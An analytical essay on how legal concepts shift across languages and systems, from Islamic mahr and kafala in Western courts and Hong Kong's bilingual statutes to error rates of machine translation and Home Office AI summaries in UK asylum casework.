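A clause in the contract may prevent this. In *Nathoo v Nathoo* (1996), an Ismaili Muslim couple in British Columbia had agreed that the husband would owe a $20,000 mahr in addition to his obligations under Canadian law, and the court enforced it. In *El-Jaroudi v El-Mikati* (2020), the contract had no such clause, and an expert said the deferred mahr ended the wife's claims to the husband's other assets. The court refused to enforce the mahr because it would have replaced her rights under Canadian law.

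### Why similar attitudes produce different results

Pascale Fournier, a Canadian legal scholar, has studied how mahr changes in Western courts. In *The reception of Muslim family laws in western liberal states*, Fournier (2005) explains that judges may have to apply a foreign country's law, or they may fit mahr into their own. *Comparative Law at the Intersection of Religion and Gender* (2009) covers mahr cases in Canada, the United States, France and Germany. Fournier finds that courts use three ideas both to accept Islamic law and to exclude it: legal pluralism, which gives weight to a community's own norms; formal equality, which applies the same rules to everyone; and substantive equality, which considers whether the result is fair to people in unequal positions.

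The cases above fit this analysis well. Applying formal equality led to a $10,000 award for Houida Odatalla but cost the wife in *Khan* $50,000. The judge in *Nathoo* enforced the mahr partly out of respect for cultural diversity. In *Kaddoura v Hammoud* (1998), an Ontario judge took the religious character of a mahr equally seriously, but for that reason refused to enforce it and enter the "religious thicket". A judge's general attitude to Islamic law therefore does not reliably predict who will win.

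Fournier also asks whether courts break up a religious institution when they treat it as one fixed thing. Many of these decisions suggest that they do. Judges can easily enforce a sum of money, but they often leave out the conditions under which the husband would owe it. The New Zealand appeal shows that contract law does not require them to leave those conditions out.

### How a court chooses a category

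Most of the American judges applied local law. When a case has links to several countries, a court may first have to decide whose law governs, which depends on *characterisation*. The BGH went through this process in *IPRspr 2009-62* (2009). An Iranian couple had married in Tehran in 1992 with a mahr of 15 million rials, a Koran, a mirror and a pair of candlesticks. They moved to Germany, became German citizens and divorced there in 2006. By then, inflation had reduced the value of the 15 million rials to €1,428.23. The wife wanted €13,204.60, because Iranian law adjusts a mahr for inflation.

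1. **Identify the question.** The court had to decide whether the debt had grown with inflation.
2. **Choose a category.** German rules had separate categories for contracts, maintenance, matrimonial property and other "general effects of marriage".
3. **Find the law attached to it.** Matrimonial property stayed under the law that applied at the wedding, which was Iran's. General effects followed the couple's current shared nationality, which was German.
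4. **Apply that law.** Under Iranian law she would get €13,204.60. German law allowed an adjustment only in limited circumstances.

The BGH declined to classify the mahr as maintenance because a mahr does not depend on the wife's needs. It also rejected matrimonial property, since a mahr can be purely symbolic and does not vary with what the husband earns during the marriage. Treating the mahr as a contract would have ignored its basis in marriage law. The judges therefore chose general effects of marriage, a category for matters that the more specific ones do not cover.

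They then refused the adjustment under German law. Nobody had shown that the inflation was unforeseeable in 1992, and German divorce law protected the wife better than Iranian law. The judges said it did not matter whether she actually benefited from that protection. She received €1,428.23, about a ninth of what she had claimed.

### Whose concepts should govern?

Lawyers have argued about the second step since the 1890s, often using the Maltese marriage case, which a court in French-ruled Algiers decided in 1889. A couple had married in Malta and moved to Algeria, where the husband bought land. After he died, his widow claimed the use of a quarter of it under Maltese law. Under French rules, French law governed inheritance of the land and gave her no such right, but Maltese law governed the couple's matrimonial property. The court classed her claim as matrimonial property, so she won.

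Franz Kahn in Germany and Étienne Bartin in France argued that a court should characterise a foreign institution by the concepts of its own law, because it is applying its own country's rules and has to know what their terms mean. The main objection is that those concepts were developed without the foreign institution in mind. A judge may find no good match, as the BGH did, or may choose a familiar category and overlook what does not fit.

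Other writers wanted the claim characterised under the foreign law, because that law defines the institution. This is circular, because the court characterises the claim to find out which law applies. The foreign label may also not help. The BGH noted that Iranian law classifies mahr as an "effect of marriage", which sounds exactly like the German category. But Islamic legal writing uses that term for every right and duty of marriage, so it could not settle how German law should characterise mahr.

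Ernst Rabel, a pioneer of comparative law, proposed in 1931 that courts use categories drawn from a comparison of many legal systems, so as not to favour either country's concepts. The usual objection is that a judge cannot survey the world's family laws for every case. The judge may also find only that countries disagree.

In its 2026 judgment, the BGH says that a German court must first understand the foreign institution's purpose from the foreign law's point of view. The court then compares its function with those of German institutions and assigns it to a category built from German concepts. This seems the most workable approach for a national court because the judge must understand the institution before classifying it, though the classification can still deprive a wife of most of her mahr.

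The European Union's 2016 regulation on matrimonial property has its own definition of the term, which includes all property relations between spouses that result from the marriage. The BGH therefore held that it covers an ordinary mahr. Both definitions applied in the 2026 case. The judges treated the mahr as matrimonial property to decide whether German courts could hear the claim. They treated it as a general effect of marriage to decide which law governed, because the regulation's rules on governing law generally apply only to marriages from 29 January 2019 onwards.

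The couple had married in Tehran in 2010 with a mahr of 814 gold coins, and both later became refugees in Germany. Under the German category, German law would normally have applied. But the Refugee Convention protects rights that a refugee acquired earlier, so the judges applied Iranian law. The wife had given back one coin in the divorce and won €293,230.40 for the other 813.

In Iran she could have freely enforced only 110 coins, worth about €39,700 at the court's valuation. For the rest, she would have had to prove that her husband could pay. The German courts treated this limit as a rule about enforcement in Iran rather than part of the debt, so they did not apply it. German law also protects debtors, but the wife's claim was still stronger than it would have been in Iran. A court can therefore apply foreign law and still omit part of the foreign concept.

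### Kafala: care without adoption

Most Muslim countries do not allow adoption in the Western sense, which gives a child new legal parents. Under *kafala*, an adult promises to care for, educate and protect a child as a parent would. The child keeps the original family ties and does not become the guardian's heir. Translating kafala as "adoption" would therefore overstate the legal change, but "fostering" can suggest a temporary arrangement, when kafala often lasts until adulthood.

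Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) borrows the Arabic word, listing "kafalah of Islamic law" beside foster placement and adoption as ways to care for a child who cannot live with the birth family. The borrowed word shows that kafala is a separate institution, but an immigration officer cannot tell from it whether the child may join the guardians in Europe.

The EU Court of Justice answered that question in *SM v Entry Clearance Officer* (2019). A French couple living in Britain had taken in an Algerian girl under kafala after her parents abandoned her at birth. Britain refused her entry. EU law gave the young "direct descendants" of an EU citizen an automatic right to join the citizen in another member state. The court held that the girl was not a direct descendant because the category requires a biological or legal parent-child relationship, which kafala does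 not create.

The judges then turned to "other family members", a broader category that includes dependants and members of the citizen's household. States have to consider such a person's circumstances and make entry easier, but they do not have to admit everyone in this category. The court said officials must give weight to the child's best interests. They should look at how long she had lived with her guardians, how close they were, how far she depended on them, and any risk of abuse or trafficking. If the three would have a genuine family life together and she depended on her guardians, she should in principle be allowed to live with them.

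This protected the child without treating kafala as adoption. Like "general effects of marriage" in the German mahr case, "other family members" was a category for relationships that narrower categories excluded. It worked better for the girl because it required officials to look at her actual life, whereas the German category mainly determined which country's law applied. The disadvantage is uncertainty, since an adopted child would not have had to pass such an assessment.

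In *Harroudj v. France* (2012), a French woman caring for an Algerian child under kafala wanted to adopt her, but French law generally prohibits the adoption of a foreign child whose own country's law forbids it. The European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal to let her adopt did not violate the right to family life, partly because the child could later become French and her guardian could then apply to adopt her.

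## Common law in Chinese: meanings fixed by statute, and what machine translation does with legal terms

Judges who classify a mahr try to fit a foreign concept into their own legal categories, whereas Hong Kong's lawmakers had to put their existing law into a second language. Britain ruled the territory for 155 years, and for most of that time its legislation existed only in English, although about 98% of the population was ethnically Chinese. In 1984 Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. The territory would keep the common law, but the law would have to work in Chinese as well as English.

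*Solving the Unsolvable* (Sin, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government did this for legislation. From 1989 it enacted new laws in both languages. It also translated the 514 existing ordinances, about ten million words, and finished in May 1997. The Interpretation and General Clauses Ordinance, which contains Hong Kong's general rules for reading statutes, makes the two texts equally authentic. Under section 10B, courts presume that the texts mean the same thing. If ordinary rules of interpretation cannot resolve a difference, judges choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the law's purpose.

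Many common-law terms had no Chinese equivalent. Chan and Cham, in *Bilingual legal terminology in Hong Kong*, describe four methods that the drafters used.

| Method | English term | Chinese term | Rough literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | Common assault | *putong xiji* | Ordinary attack |
| Descriptive paraphrase | Slander | *duanzan xingshi feibang* | Defamation in temporary form |
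| New word | Possession | *guanyou* | A blend of "manage" and "own" |
| Term from mainland China or Taiwan | Indecent assault | *weixie qinfan* | Indecent violation |

The fourth method is convenient but risky, because a word that already has a legal meaning can carry that meaning into the translation. Hong Kong and mainland China both call theft *daoqie*. In Hong Kong it means dishonestly appropriating someone else's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. The mainland offence requires a relatively large amount or some other feature, such as repeated thefts, burglary, carrying a weapon or picking pockets. Someone who shoplifts one cheap bottle of soy sauce therefore commits *daoqie* in Hong Kong, but probably not under the mainland definition.

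For "attempt", the drafters rejected the Chinese word *weisui* because its established meaning differed from the common-law one. Emily Poon, a scholar of legal translation whom Chan and Cham quote, objected that this would give mainland law a monopoly on the meaning of Chinese words. If Hong Kong could define its own legal terms, it could use ordinary Chinese vocabulary regardless of what the words meant elsewhere.

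### How section 10C works

Section 10C of the same ordinance does roughly what Poon wanted. According to HK Historical Laws' *Interpretation and General Clauses Ordinance* (1989), when the English text of an ordinance uses a common law expression and the Chinese text uses "an analogous expression", courts must read the ordinance "in accordance with the common law meaning of that expression". "Common law" here includes equity and refers to the law in force in Hong Kong. The section is still in the *Interpretation and General Clauses Ordinance* (2022).

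In everyday English, "consideration" means careful thought, but Law.asia defines the contract-law term as something of value that each party gives the other. Common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise without it, unless the promise is in a formal deed. In the 1997 article *Towards a Bilingual Legal System*, Cheung calls it an alien concept in civil-law countries, which include mainland China.

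Hong Kong's usual Chinese term for consideration in contract law is *daijia* (代價), which in everyday Chinese means the price or cost of something, including a personal sacrifice. The legal and everyday meanings overlap in an ordinary sale but differ in boundary cases.

| Situation | *Daijia* in the everyday sense | Consideration at common law |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer pays $5,000 for a motorbike | Yes | Yes |
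| An owner sells a flat worth millions for $1 | Barely | Yes. Courts do not ask whether the price was fair |
| A passer-by breaks an arm rescuing a stranger, who afterwards promises $10,000 | Yes, a heavy one | No. The sacrifice came before the promise |

Suppose an ordinance gives a right to anyone who has provided "consideration" for a promise, and its Chinese text says *daijia*. The rescuer reads the Chinese and concludes that a broken arm counts as *daijia*. But "consideration" in the English text is a common-law expression, and *daijia* is the analogous expression in the Chinese. Section 10C therefore requires a judge to apply the common-law meaning, and the rescuer loses under either text.

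The choice of Chinese word therefore matters little to the judge. *Translated Chinese as a legal language in Hong Kong legislation* gives *yueyin* for "consideration", while the online legal dictionary TransLegal gives *duijia* and notes that Hong Kong uses *daijia*. In a Hong Kong ordinance, any of the three would lead to the same case law, provided that the court accepted it as analogous to the English term.

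The section can also correct a reader's understanding of a familiar word. Hong Kong and Taiwan both translate "offer" as *yaoyue*. Cheung explains that someone who makes an offer at common law can withdraw it unless the other side has given consideration for keeping it open, whereas an offer under civil law may be irrevocable without consideration. A Taiwanese lawyer reading *yaoyue* in a Hong Kong statute would recognise the word but could easily misunderstand its legal effect.

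### Words that section 10C does not cover

The section covers only expressions of the common law, but statutes also contain many ordinary words. Tam Yuk Ha, who ran a food business, put metal trays and other items on the pavement outside her shop. A by-law prohibited any "addition" to the approved plan of the premises. For "addition", the Chinese text used *zengjian gongcheng*, which suggests added building works. On her first appeal, the court held that putting out trays could not be building works and quashed her conviction. When she was prosecuted again, a different judge read the phrase more broadly and upheld the conviction. The government later replaced the phrase with a word that simply means "add".

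The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *A Paper Discussing Cases Where the Two Language Texts of an Enactment*, which government drafters wrote in 1997, notes that the alleged offences took place in December 1995. The Chinese text did not become authentic until April 1996. Tam therefore won the first appeal because of a text that had no legal force when she put out the trays, and the court did not address this.

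In *T v Commissioner of Police* (2014), the Court of Final Appeal held by three votes to two that a dance show in a pedestrian precinct did not need a licence. The law covered entertainment to which the public is "admitted", which is *ruchang* in the Chinese text, literally "enter a venue". The majority placed great weight on the Chinese word for "venue" and treated the organiser's control over who could attend as crucial. The minority thought the two texts differed and preferred the English meaning.

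Chan and Cham think the drafter added "venue" partly because a literal translation of "admitted" sounds wrong in Chinese next to "entertainment". The addition helped to narrow a public safety law. But the judges could at least see both texts, as EU judges can when comparing language versions, and explain which one they followed.

### Does the reader know what the judge knows?

Critics of Hong Kong's solution usually object that section 10C fixes the meaning of a term for judges but not for the people who have to obey the law. Someone without legal training will still read *daijia* as "price" and have no reason to suspect a technical meaning. The official drafting policy was to put accuracy before readability, and critics say even lawyers find the older Chinese texts incomprehensible.

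An example in the drafters' 1997 paper supports the objection, although they used it to make a different point. An imaginary law bans the use of "sharp" objects, and the word in the Chinese text is *jian*, which covers only objects with a fine point, not thin blades. The drafters argue that if the legislature clearly meant to ban blades too, a court may have to stretch the Chinese word to include them. A person who had relied on the Chinese text could then be guilty of something its wording did not cover.

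Officials also had reasons not to draw attention to the problem. The same paper recommends saying "the Chinese text" instead of "the Chinese translation", and calling a translation error a "difference of meaning". This advice follows from the equal status of the two texts, but Lee (2020) argues in *Bilingualism and Law in Hong Kong* that their equality depends on denying that one is a translation of the other. A reader who doesn't know that *daijia* stands for an English concept has less reason to look for that concept.

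King-kui Sin and Derek Roebuck answered the objection in 1996 with what they called "total equivalence". Hong Kong's law is common law, so any Chinese term in it has to be understood by reference to the common law, however the drafters came up with it. A Chinese word can label the concept without describing it, just as an English word can. An English speaker who has never studied contracts will not guess what "consideration" means, and may well think it means thoughtfulness.

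This is a good answer as far as word choice goes. No Chinese term could have conveyed the whole doctrine of consideration, and lawyers get used to new terms. Chan and Cham say that *xinna*, a word coined for a court being "satisfied" of something, seemed strange for about a decade but is now common in the profession.

Section 10C does less for access to the law, because it refers readers of the Chinese text to cases that many of them cannot read. An English speaker can look up the cases that define "consideration", but most of those cases have never appeared in Chinese. In the early 2000s, Hong Kong's judiciary called translating every judgment "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective", and said that a translated judgment has no legal status.

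Some terms are also needlessly misleading. "Summary judgment", which a court can give without a trial if there is no credible defence, became *jianyi panjue*, "simple and easy judgment". Chan and Cham would add the word for "procedure" to make clear that the procedure is what is simple. The translation of "loss of time" order is worse. Under such an order, time a prisoner spent in custody during a hopeless appeal does not count towards the sentence. Some lawyers and judges call this *jianshi*, "subtract time", which a prisoner could easily take to mean a shorter sentence, when the order in effect makes it longer.

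### Canada's paired terms

Canada's Parliament chose to show some of these differences in the text of its statutes. Federal statutes such as the Crown Liability Act also have to work in Quebec, and many of them print a civil-law term beside the common-law one. The Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act, for example, lists a "hypothec" beside a "mortgage" when it defines a secured creditor. Under section 8.2 of the federal Interpretation Act, the civil-law term or meaning applies in Quebec and the common-law one in the other provinces.

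Pairing avoids the problem in *Gulf Oil*, where the French text used a civil-law concept and the English text a common-law one. A Quebec notary who reads "mortgage, hypothec" does not have to guess whether Parliament meant to include the local institution. But pairing makes sentences longer, and readers may not know which half of the pair applies to them.

Hong Kong could not have used Canada's method for "consideration". That method pairs terms for two established legal concepts, each with its own territory, and lets each term keep its existing meaning. Hong Kong has one legal system, and Chinese had no separate concept of consideration to pair with the English one. Section 10C instead gives a Chinese word the common law meaning.

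### Translating judgments with language models

Hong Kong's untranslated case law is an obvious candidate for machine translation. Sin and colleagues describe earlier attempts that had little success. One team of scholars condensed the cases into bilingual digests of legal principles, but lawyers can disagree about what principle a case stands for. A government subcommittee set up in 1998 had 25 judgments translated within three months, but there was no public sign of it after that. Sin and colleagues propose a system in which several language models serve as translator, annotator and proofreader, and human experts correct their output.

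Two of the same researchers then built and tested such a system. Xuan and Kit (2026), in *TransLaw*, first collected 344 judgments of the Court of Final Appeal from 1997 to 2022, with their official Chinese translations. This gave them 11,099 pairs of matching sentences. Their system divides the work among seven agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. A coordinator splits the judgment into sentences and keeps a record of the finished ones.
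2. A terminology agent finds the legal terms in each sentence and looks them up in the Department of Justice's official glossary.
3. A translator writes a draft, using the glossary terms exactly as given.
4. Four reviewers check the meaning, the legal terms, the citations and the style.
5. If a reviewer objects, the translator revises the draft. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

Xuan and Kit tested 13 models, both inside this system and as single translators. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with xCOMET-XL, a program trained to judge translation quality. The table shows five of the models.

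| Model | Working alone | In TransLaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.42 | 85.12 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 67.45 | 83.53 |
| Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 81.86 |
| ChatLaw-33B (trained for law) | 62.50 | 79.29 |
| ChatLaw-13B (trained for law) | 58.50 | 76.26 |

Every model gained about 16 to 18 points. Even ChatLaw-13B, the weakest of the 13, scored higher inside TransLaw than GPT-4o did alone. Legal training did not help much, perhaps because the legal models were built on weaker general ones. All these models are well behind the best current ones, so the differences between the two columns are more informative than the scores.

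To measure the glossary's contribution, Xuan and Kit removed it and reran the system with three of the models. Qwen-14B's score fell from 81.86 to 77.11, and the other two also lost between four and five points. The glossary was important, but most of the improvement over a single translator seems to have come from elsewhere. Removing the coordinator or the translator lowered scores more than removing the glossary did.

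The official translations presumably follow the official terminology, so a system that looks up the same terms will produce sentences that resemble them. This helps a court that wants consistent Chinese, but the scores cannot show whether a reader would understand *daijia* correctly. An average over thousands of sentences doesn't show how many legal concepts the system replaced with different ones.

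Ten certified legal translators also compared three translations of a 200-paragraph judgment from 2021, which were the official translation, one by GPT-4o alone and one by GPT-4o in TransLaw. TransLaw scored best for accuracy and overall, while the official translation scored better for coherence and style. The accuracy result is surprising because the evaluators' instructions presented the official translation as the "gold" standard. One judgment is also a small sample of a court's work. The cost difference is less doubtful. Xuan and Kit estimate that translating this judgment would cost $1,390 with a human translator, 35 cents with TransLaw and about $464 with TransLaw and a human editor.

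The evaluators' notes on one passage show what kinds of errors remained. The English referred to "anti-China forces". GPT-4o on its own wrote *fan hua*, which can also suggest hostility to Chinese people. TransLaw used *fan zhong*, as the official version does, but wrote "some" anti-China forces. The evaluators marked both *fan hua* and the added "some" as changes of meaning, and they found omissions in both versions. None of these errors involved a term of art, so a legal glossary would not have helped.

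The instructions tell the terminology agent to decide whether "consideration" has its contractual or its everyday sense. They give the terminology reviewer the example that "consideration" must be translated as *daijia*, not *kaolü* ("thinking over"). That is right for a contract but wrong for a sentence like "the judge took her age into consideration". According to its instructions, the reviewer receives the Chinese draft and the glossary but not the English sentence, so it depends on the terminology agent having picked the right sense. A reviewer that applied the example strictly could turn a correct translation into a wrong one.

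### Accused or troublemaker

*Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in individual terms in more detail. About 830,000 people speak Mizo, mostly in the Indian state of Mizoram. Their High Court issues judgments in English, and many speakers rely on informal oral summaries. Professional translators put judgments into Mizo for the study, producing 13,168 sentence pairs.

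Mizo has no traditional vocabulary for the common law, so the translators borrowed many English words, but selectively. They almost always kept "court", and they kept "affidavit" about 94% of the time. They kept "accused" only 8.5% of the time and "conviction" 5%, using Mizo words otherwise. Singh and colleagues suggest that translators keep the English when a word identifies a particular institution or document, because a replacement could leave readers unsure which one is meant. A person's situation or the outcome of a case is easier to express in Mizo.

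They then trained Meta's NLLB-200, a fairly small translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on most of these sentences. They compared the model's wording with the translator's on 230 test sentences chosen for their legal terms.

| Result | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the translator | 150 | |
| Kept the English where the translator used Mizo | 50 | "Evidence" left in English |
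| Used Mizo where the translator kept the English | 19 | A Mizo word for "affidavit" |
| Changed the legal meaning | 5 | "Accused" became *pawikhawihtu*, "troublemaker" |
| Left the whole sentence in English | 4 | |
| Left something out | 2 | A missing clause |

Readers can notice most of these errors. An English word in a Mizo sentence looks foreign, and even an unfamiliar Mizo word for "affidavit" may puzzle them enough that they ask what it means.

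"The troublemaker appeared before the magistrate" is different because the sentence makes sense. It replaces the accused, who faces a charge and may be innocent, with someone who has already done something wrong. This is the simplest form of silent concept substitution, and a reader with only the Mizo version is unlikely to spot it. A missing clause can be just as hard to notice, since nothing in the remaining text shows that it is gone.

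Common measures of translation quality are also poor at detecting this. BLEU counts words and phrases that match a human translation. On this measure, the model scored 34 for sentences with abbreviations and only 20 for those with legal terms. Singh and colleagues explain that abbreviations score well because the model can copy them. When the model writes "troublemaker", which could make a defendant look guilty, BLEU counts a mismatch, just as it would for a harmless synonym.

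Five out of 230 is 2.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Five cases are also not enough to show which kinds of terms are most at risk. Singh and colleagues chose the sentences because they contained difficult terms, so the rate for a whole judgment would probably be lower. However, a model that gets "accused" wrong once may repeat the mistake throughout a criminal judgment. The study also covers only one small model and one language pair, so it is weak evidence of how often a large current model would make the same error.

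### What a glossary can and cannot fix

A glossary works best when people already agree on a counterpart and the model fails to use it. The Mizo translators had ordinary words for "accused", so a list of approved terms would probably have prevented the translation "troublemaker". Singh and colleagues suggest giving models a list of which English words to keep. This would help with "affidavit", but less with "evidence", which the translators kept in English about 37% of the time, so no single rule would have matched their choices.

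A glossary can also make translations consistent. Hong Kong judgments use three Chinese versions of the "totality principle", under which a judge sentencing someone for several offences considers whether the total sentence is too harsh. A reader could easily take these for three different principles. An official entry would give translators one version to use, but Cheung pointed out in 1997 that the government's glossary took its terms only from legislation, so terms that judges develop in their decisions may be missing.

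Looking up a term can itself replace one concept with another when the entry does not specify a legal system. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of legal terms built with language models and human experts, and gives an example. The characters that mean "patent" in Japanese law mean a special authorisation in Chinese. A program that matched characters would treat the two terms as equivalent and get the concept wrong, so the system has legal experts check the matches.

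When a term has no agreed counterpart, a glossary can only record somebody's proposal. Hong Kong's judges have translated the "starting point" of a criminal sentence both literally and as a "benchmark". Chan and Cham prefer "benchmark", because the judge goes up or down from that figure. If an editor put only one version in the glossary, every model that used it would produce the same Chinese, which would hide the disagreement without resolving it. Hong Kong's official glossaries also give no definitions, so a model can learn from them that "consideration" is *daijia*, but not that a past sacrifice doesn't count as consideration.

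Poon proposed a more useful kind of dictionary in 2010. For each term, the editor would summarise the facts and reasoning of the leading cases and add the definition from legislation before choosing a Chinese translation. Chan and Cham say that nobody has yet published such a dictionary. It would give translators and models the boundary cases that a list of equivalents leaves out. It could also mark terms that have no settled translation, and a model could then keep the English term and add a short explanation.

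Even this would not give a reader the certainty that section 10C gives a judge. *Daijia* has a fixed meaning in Hong Kong's ordinances because the legislature decided whose concept counts. No legislature has done this for the words people use about their own lives, so a model that can look up a benefits office's definition of "carer" still has to ask the claimant what she means by it.

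## AI systems that restate a person's case for an official

People who take a problem to a court or a government office often need someone to restate it in terms the office can act on. Lawyers, court clerks and caseworkers were doing this long before AI models existed. They can turn a vague complaint into a claim that succeeds, but that claim may not be the one the person wanted to make.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces how an experience becomes a dispute. A shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years may take his trouble breathing for granted. He *names* the injury when he starts to see his condition as a problem. He *blames* someone when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and he *claims* when he asks them for a remedy. Most people with an injury drop out of this process, usually early.

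Those who continue may find that their claim has changed. People hurt by a faulty product may want the manufacturer to make it safer, but courts award only money for unintentional harm of this kind, so their lawyers ask for money. Lawyers vary in how much they change a claim. Maureen Cain observed English solicitors and found that the client set the goal in 67 of 82 cases. Stewart Macaulay found that lawyers typically talked people out of small consumer complaints, sometimes for fear of offending businesses that might hire them.

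Mather and Yngvesson, in *Language, Audience, and the Transformation of Disputes*, call the most common change to a dispute *narrowing*. Whoever handles the dispute fits it into an established category, and facts outside the category stop mattering. In one of their examples, Elifatio, a Chagga farmer in Tanzania, accused a richer relative, Richard, of uprooting his seedlings. Richard told a village hearing that he had pulled them up because they stood on a public path, and he won.

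Elifatio then went to court. A civil suit required a filing fee, so a court clerk suggested a criminal case instead, and Elifatio accused Richard of maliciously destroying his property. Richard now denied the charge, and Elifatio had no witnesses. The magistrate ruled that the two men's relationship was irrelevant, nobody asked whose land the seedlings had stood on, and Elifatio lost. The criminal charge cost him nothing and got him a hearing within a week, but it required proof he did not have.

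A Thai father made a different mistake after an ox cart killed his son. By custom, the driver's father owed him compensation. The legal code instead held the driver, a 16-year-old girl, responsible, so the boy's father brought a private criminal case against her. He lost because he had never registered his marriage to the boy's mother, and without that registration the code allowed the mother to sue but not him.

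### What an asylum claim has to show

An asylum caseworker also has to fit a life story into a category, and a mistake can send someone back to persecution. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) sets out the test that British officials apply under the 1951 Refugee Convention. In simplified form, the claimant must meet these conditions:

- They have a characteristic connected with race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, such as people of a certain sexual orientation.
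- They fear persecution in their own country because of it.
- There is a reasonable likelihood that they would face this persecution if they returned.
- They would not get protection there.
- They could not live safely in another part of the country.

The claimant has to show that the first two are more likely than not. "Reasonable likelihood" is a lower standard.

A shopkeeper might tell his interviewer that an armed group came every month for money, and that when he stopped paying, the men wrote on his door that he was "with the others". A summary might read, "The claimant fears an armed group because he refused to pay extortion money." This describes a victim of crime, and crime alone does not make someone a refugee. But the writing on the door suggests that the men took him for a political opponent, which could bring him within the Refugee Convention. By leaving that out, the summary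 replaces possible political persecution with crime, even though everything it says is true.

### The Home Office pilots

In 2024 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, began testing two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers a caseworker's questions about a country by finding and summarising the official policy notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both.

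| | ACS (interview summaries) | APS (policy search) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases recorded with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases recorded without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a drop from 72 minutes to about 49. Users said the summary refreshed their memory and helped them quickly see what the claim was about.

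These figures are rough. The Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative, and caseworkers recorded their own times. Only 26 ACS users answered the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office left out the second-phase survey results because only six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics often repeat that 23% of users, apparently six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

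Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed those from the pilot. The Home Office did not publish a breakdown of the errors, so outsiders cannot tell how many were wrong dates and how many resembled the example of the shopkeeper's door.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without ACS, but the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, which weakens this evidence. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but someone misled by a plausible summary would probably not know it.

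Caseworkers could not easily check a summary themselves, because its statements had no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. References would probably have made the tool faster to use and safer. APS seems to have handled references better. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, though they still had to open the full policy note before relying on its output.

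### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got APS in July 2025 and ACS in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended, investigated them for six months with the help of two MPs. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), found that the Home Office had refused to release the instructions it gives the model and had no plans for an independent audit.

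The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts sampled 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first check. At a second stage, the experts examined 56 summaries and failed 30, which is 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group admits that it does not know exactly what counted as a failure. If the second stage was a closer look at doubtful summaries, 15% is the better estimate of the error rate.

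Either figure is higher than the pilot's 9%, and the consequences are worse because most summaries now go unchecked. In the pilot, specialists stopped the faulty summaries they found, but now most faulty summaries presumably reach a caseworker. ORG puts the share that experts checked at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate may be too high, since only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision the previous September, but the lower number would still put the share below 1%.

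The government's main answer is that caseworkers do not rely on the summary. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the source. Both statements could be true, because a caseworker can read the transcript as the rules require without comparing it with the summary line by line.

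ORG's lawyers suspect that caseworkers skip some of the reading, because otherwise the tool would save no time. The pilot does not prove this. A person can read a long transcript in 49 minutes, and a caseworker who knows what to look for from the summary could read it faster. However, people tend to trust a computer's output too much. A caseworker who has just read that the shopkeeper fears extortion may pay little attention to the sentence about his door.

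The claimant is in a poor position to help because he and his lawyer can get the transcript and recording of the interview but not the summary, and nobody tells him that a summary exists. Mather and Yngvesson describe mediators among the Zinacantan people of Mexico who rephrase both sides' accounts until the parties accept a single version. An outsider may find that version badly skewed, but the parties, unlike the claimant, know what it contains.

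There is little sign yet that the tools have sped up the system as a whole. ORG calculates that the Home Office has made about 42% fewer first decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. But these figures do not show that AI slowed decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so there may have been fewer cases to decide.

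The same article reports that the official inspector of borders and immigration had asked ORG for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. It also says that in January OpenAI will retire the model the tools use. The article calls this model GPT-4, while ORG says it is GPT-4o. Both are far behind current models, and the Home Office will have to measure error rates again once it replaces the model.

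### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

Claimants and their witnesses use AI too. In *AA v SOSHD*, decided on 5 October 2026, a man appealed against the refusal of his protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that the two had been politically active together in Egypt. YR certified that the man was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) recounts that the judge at the hearing asked YR how he had drafted the letter. YR said that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed a strange sentence at the end, plainly a chatbot's message to its user, offering to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or to use "more neutral wording".

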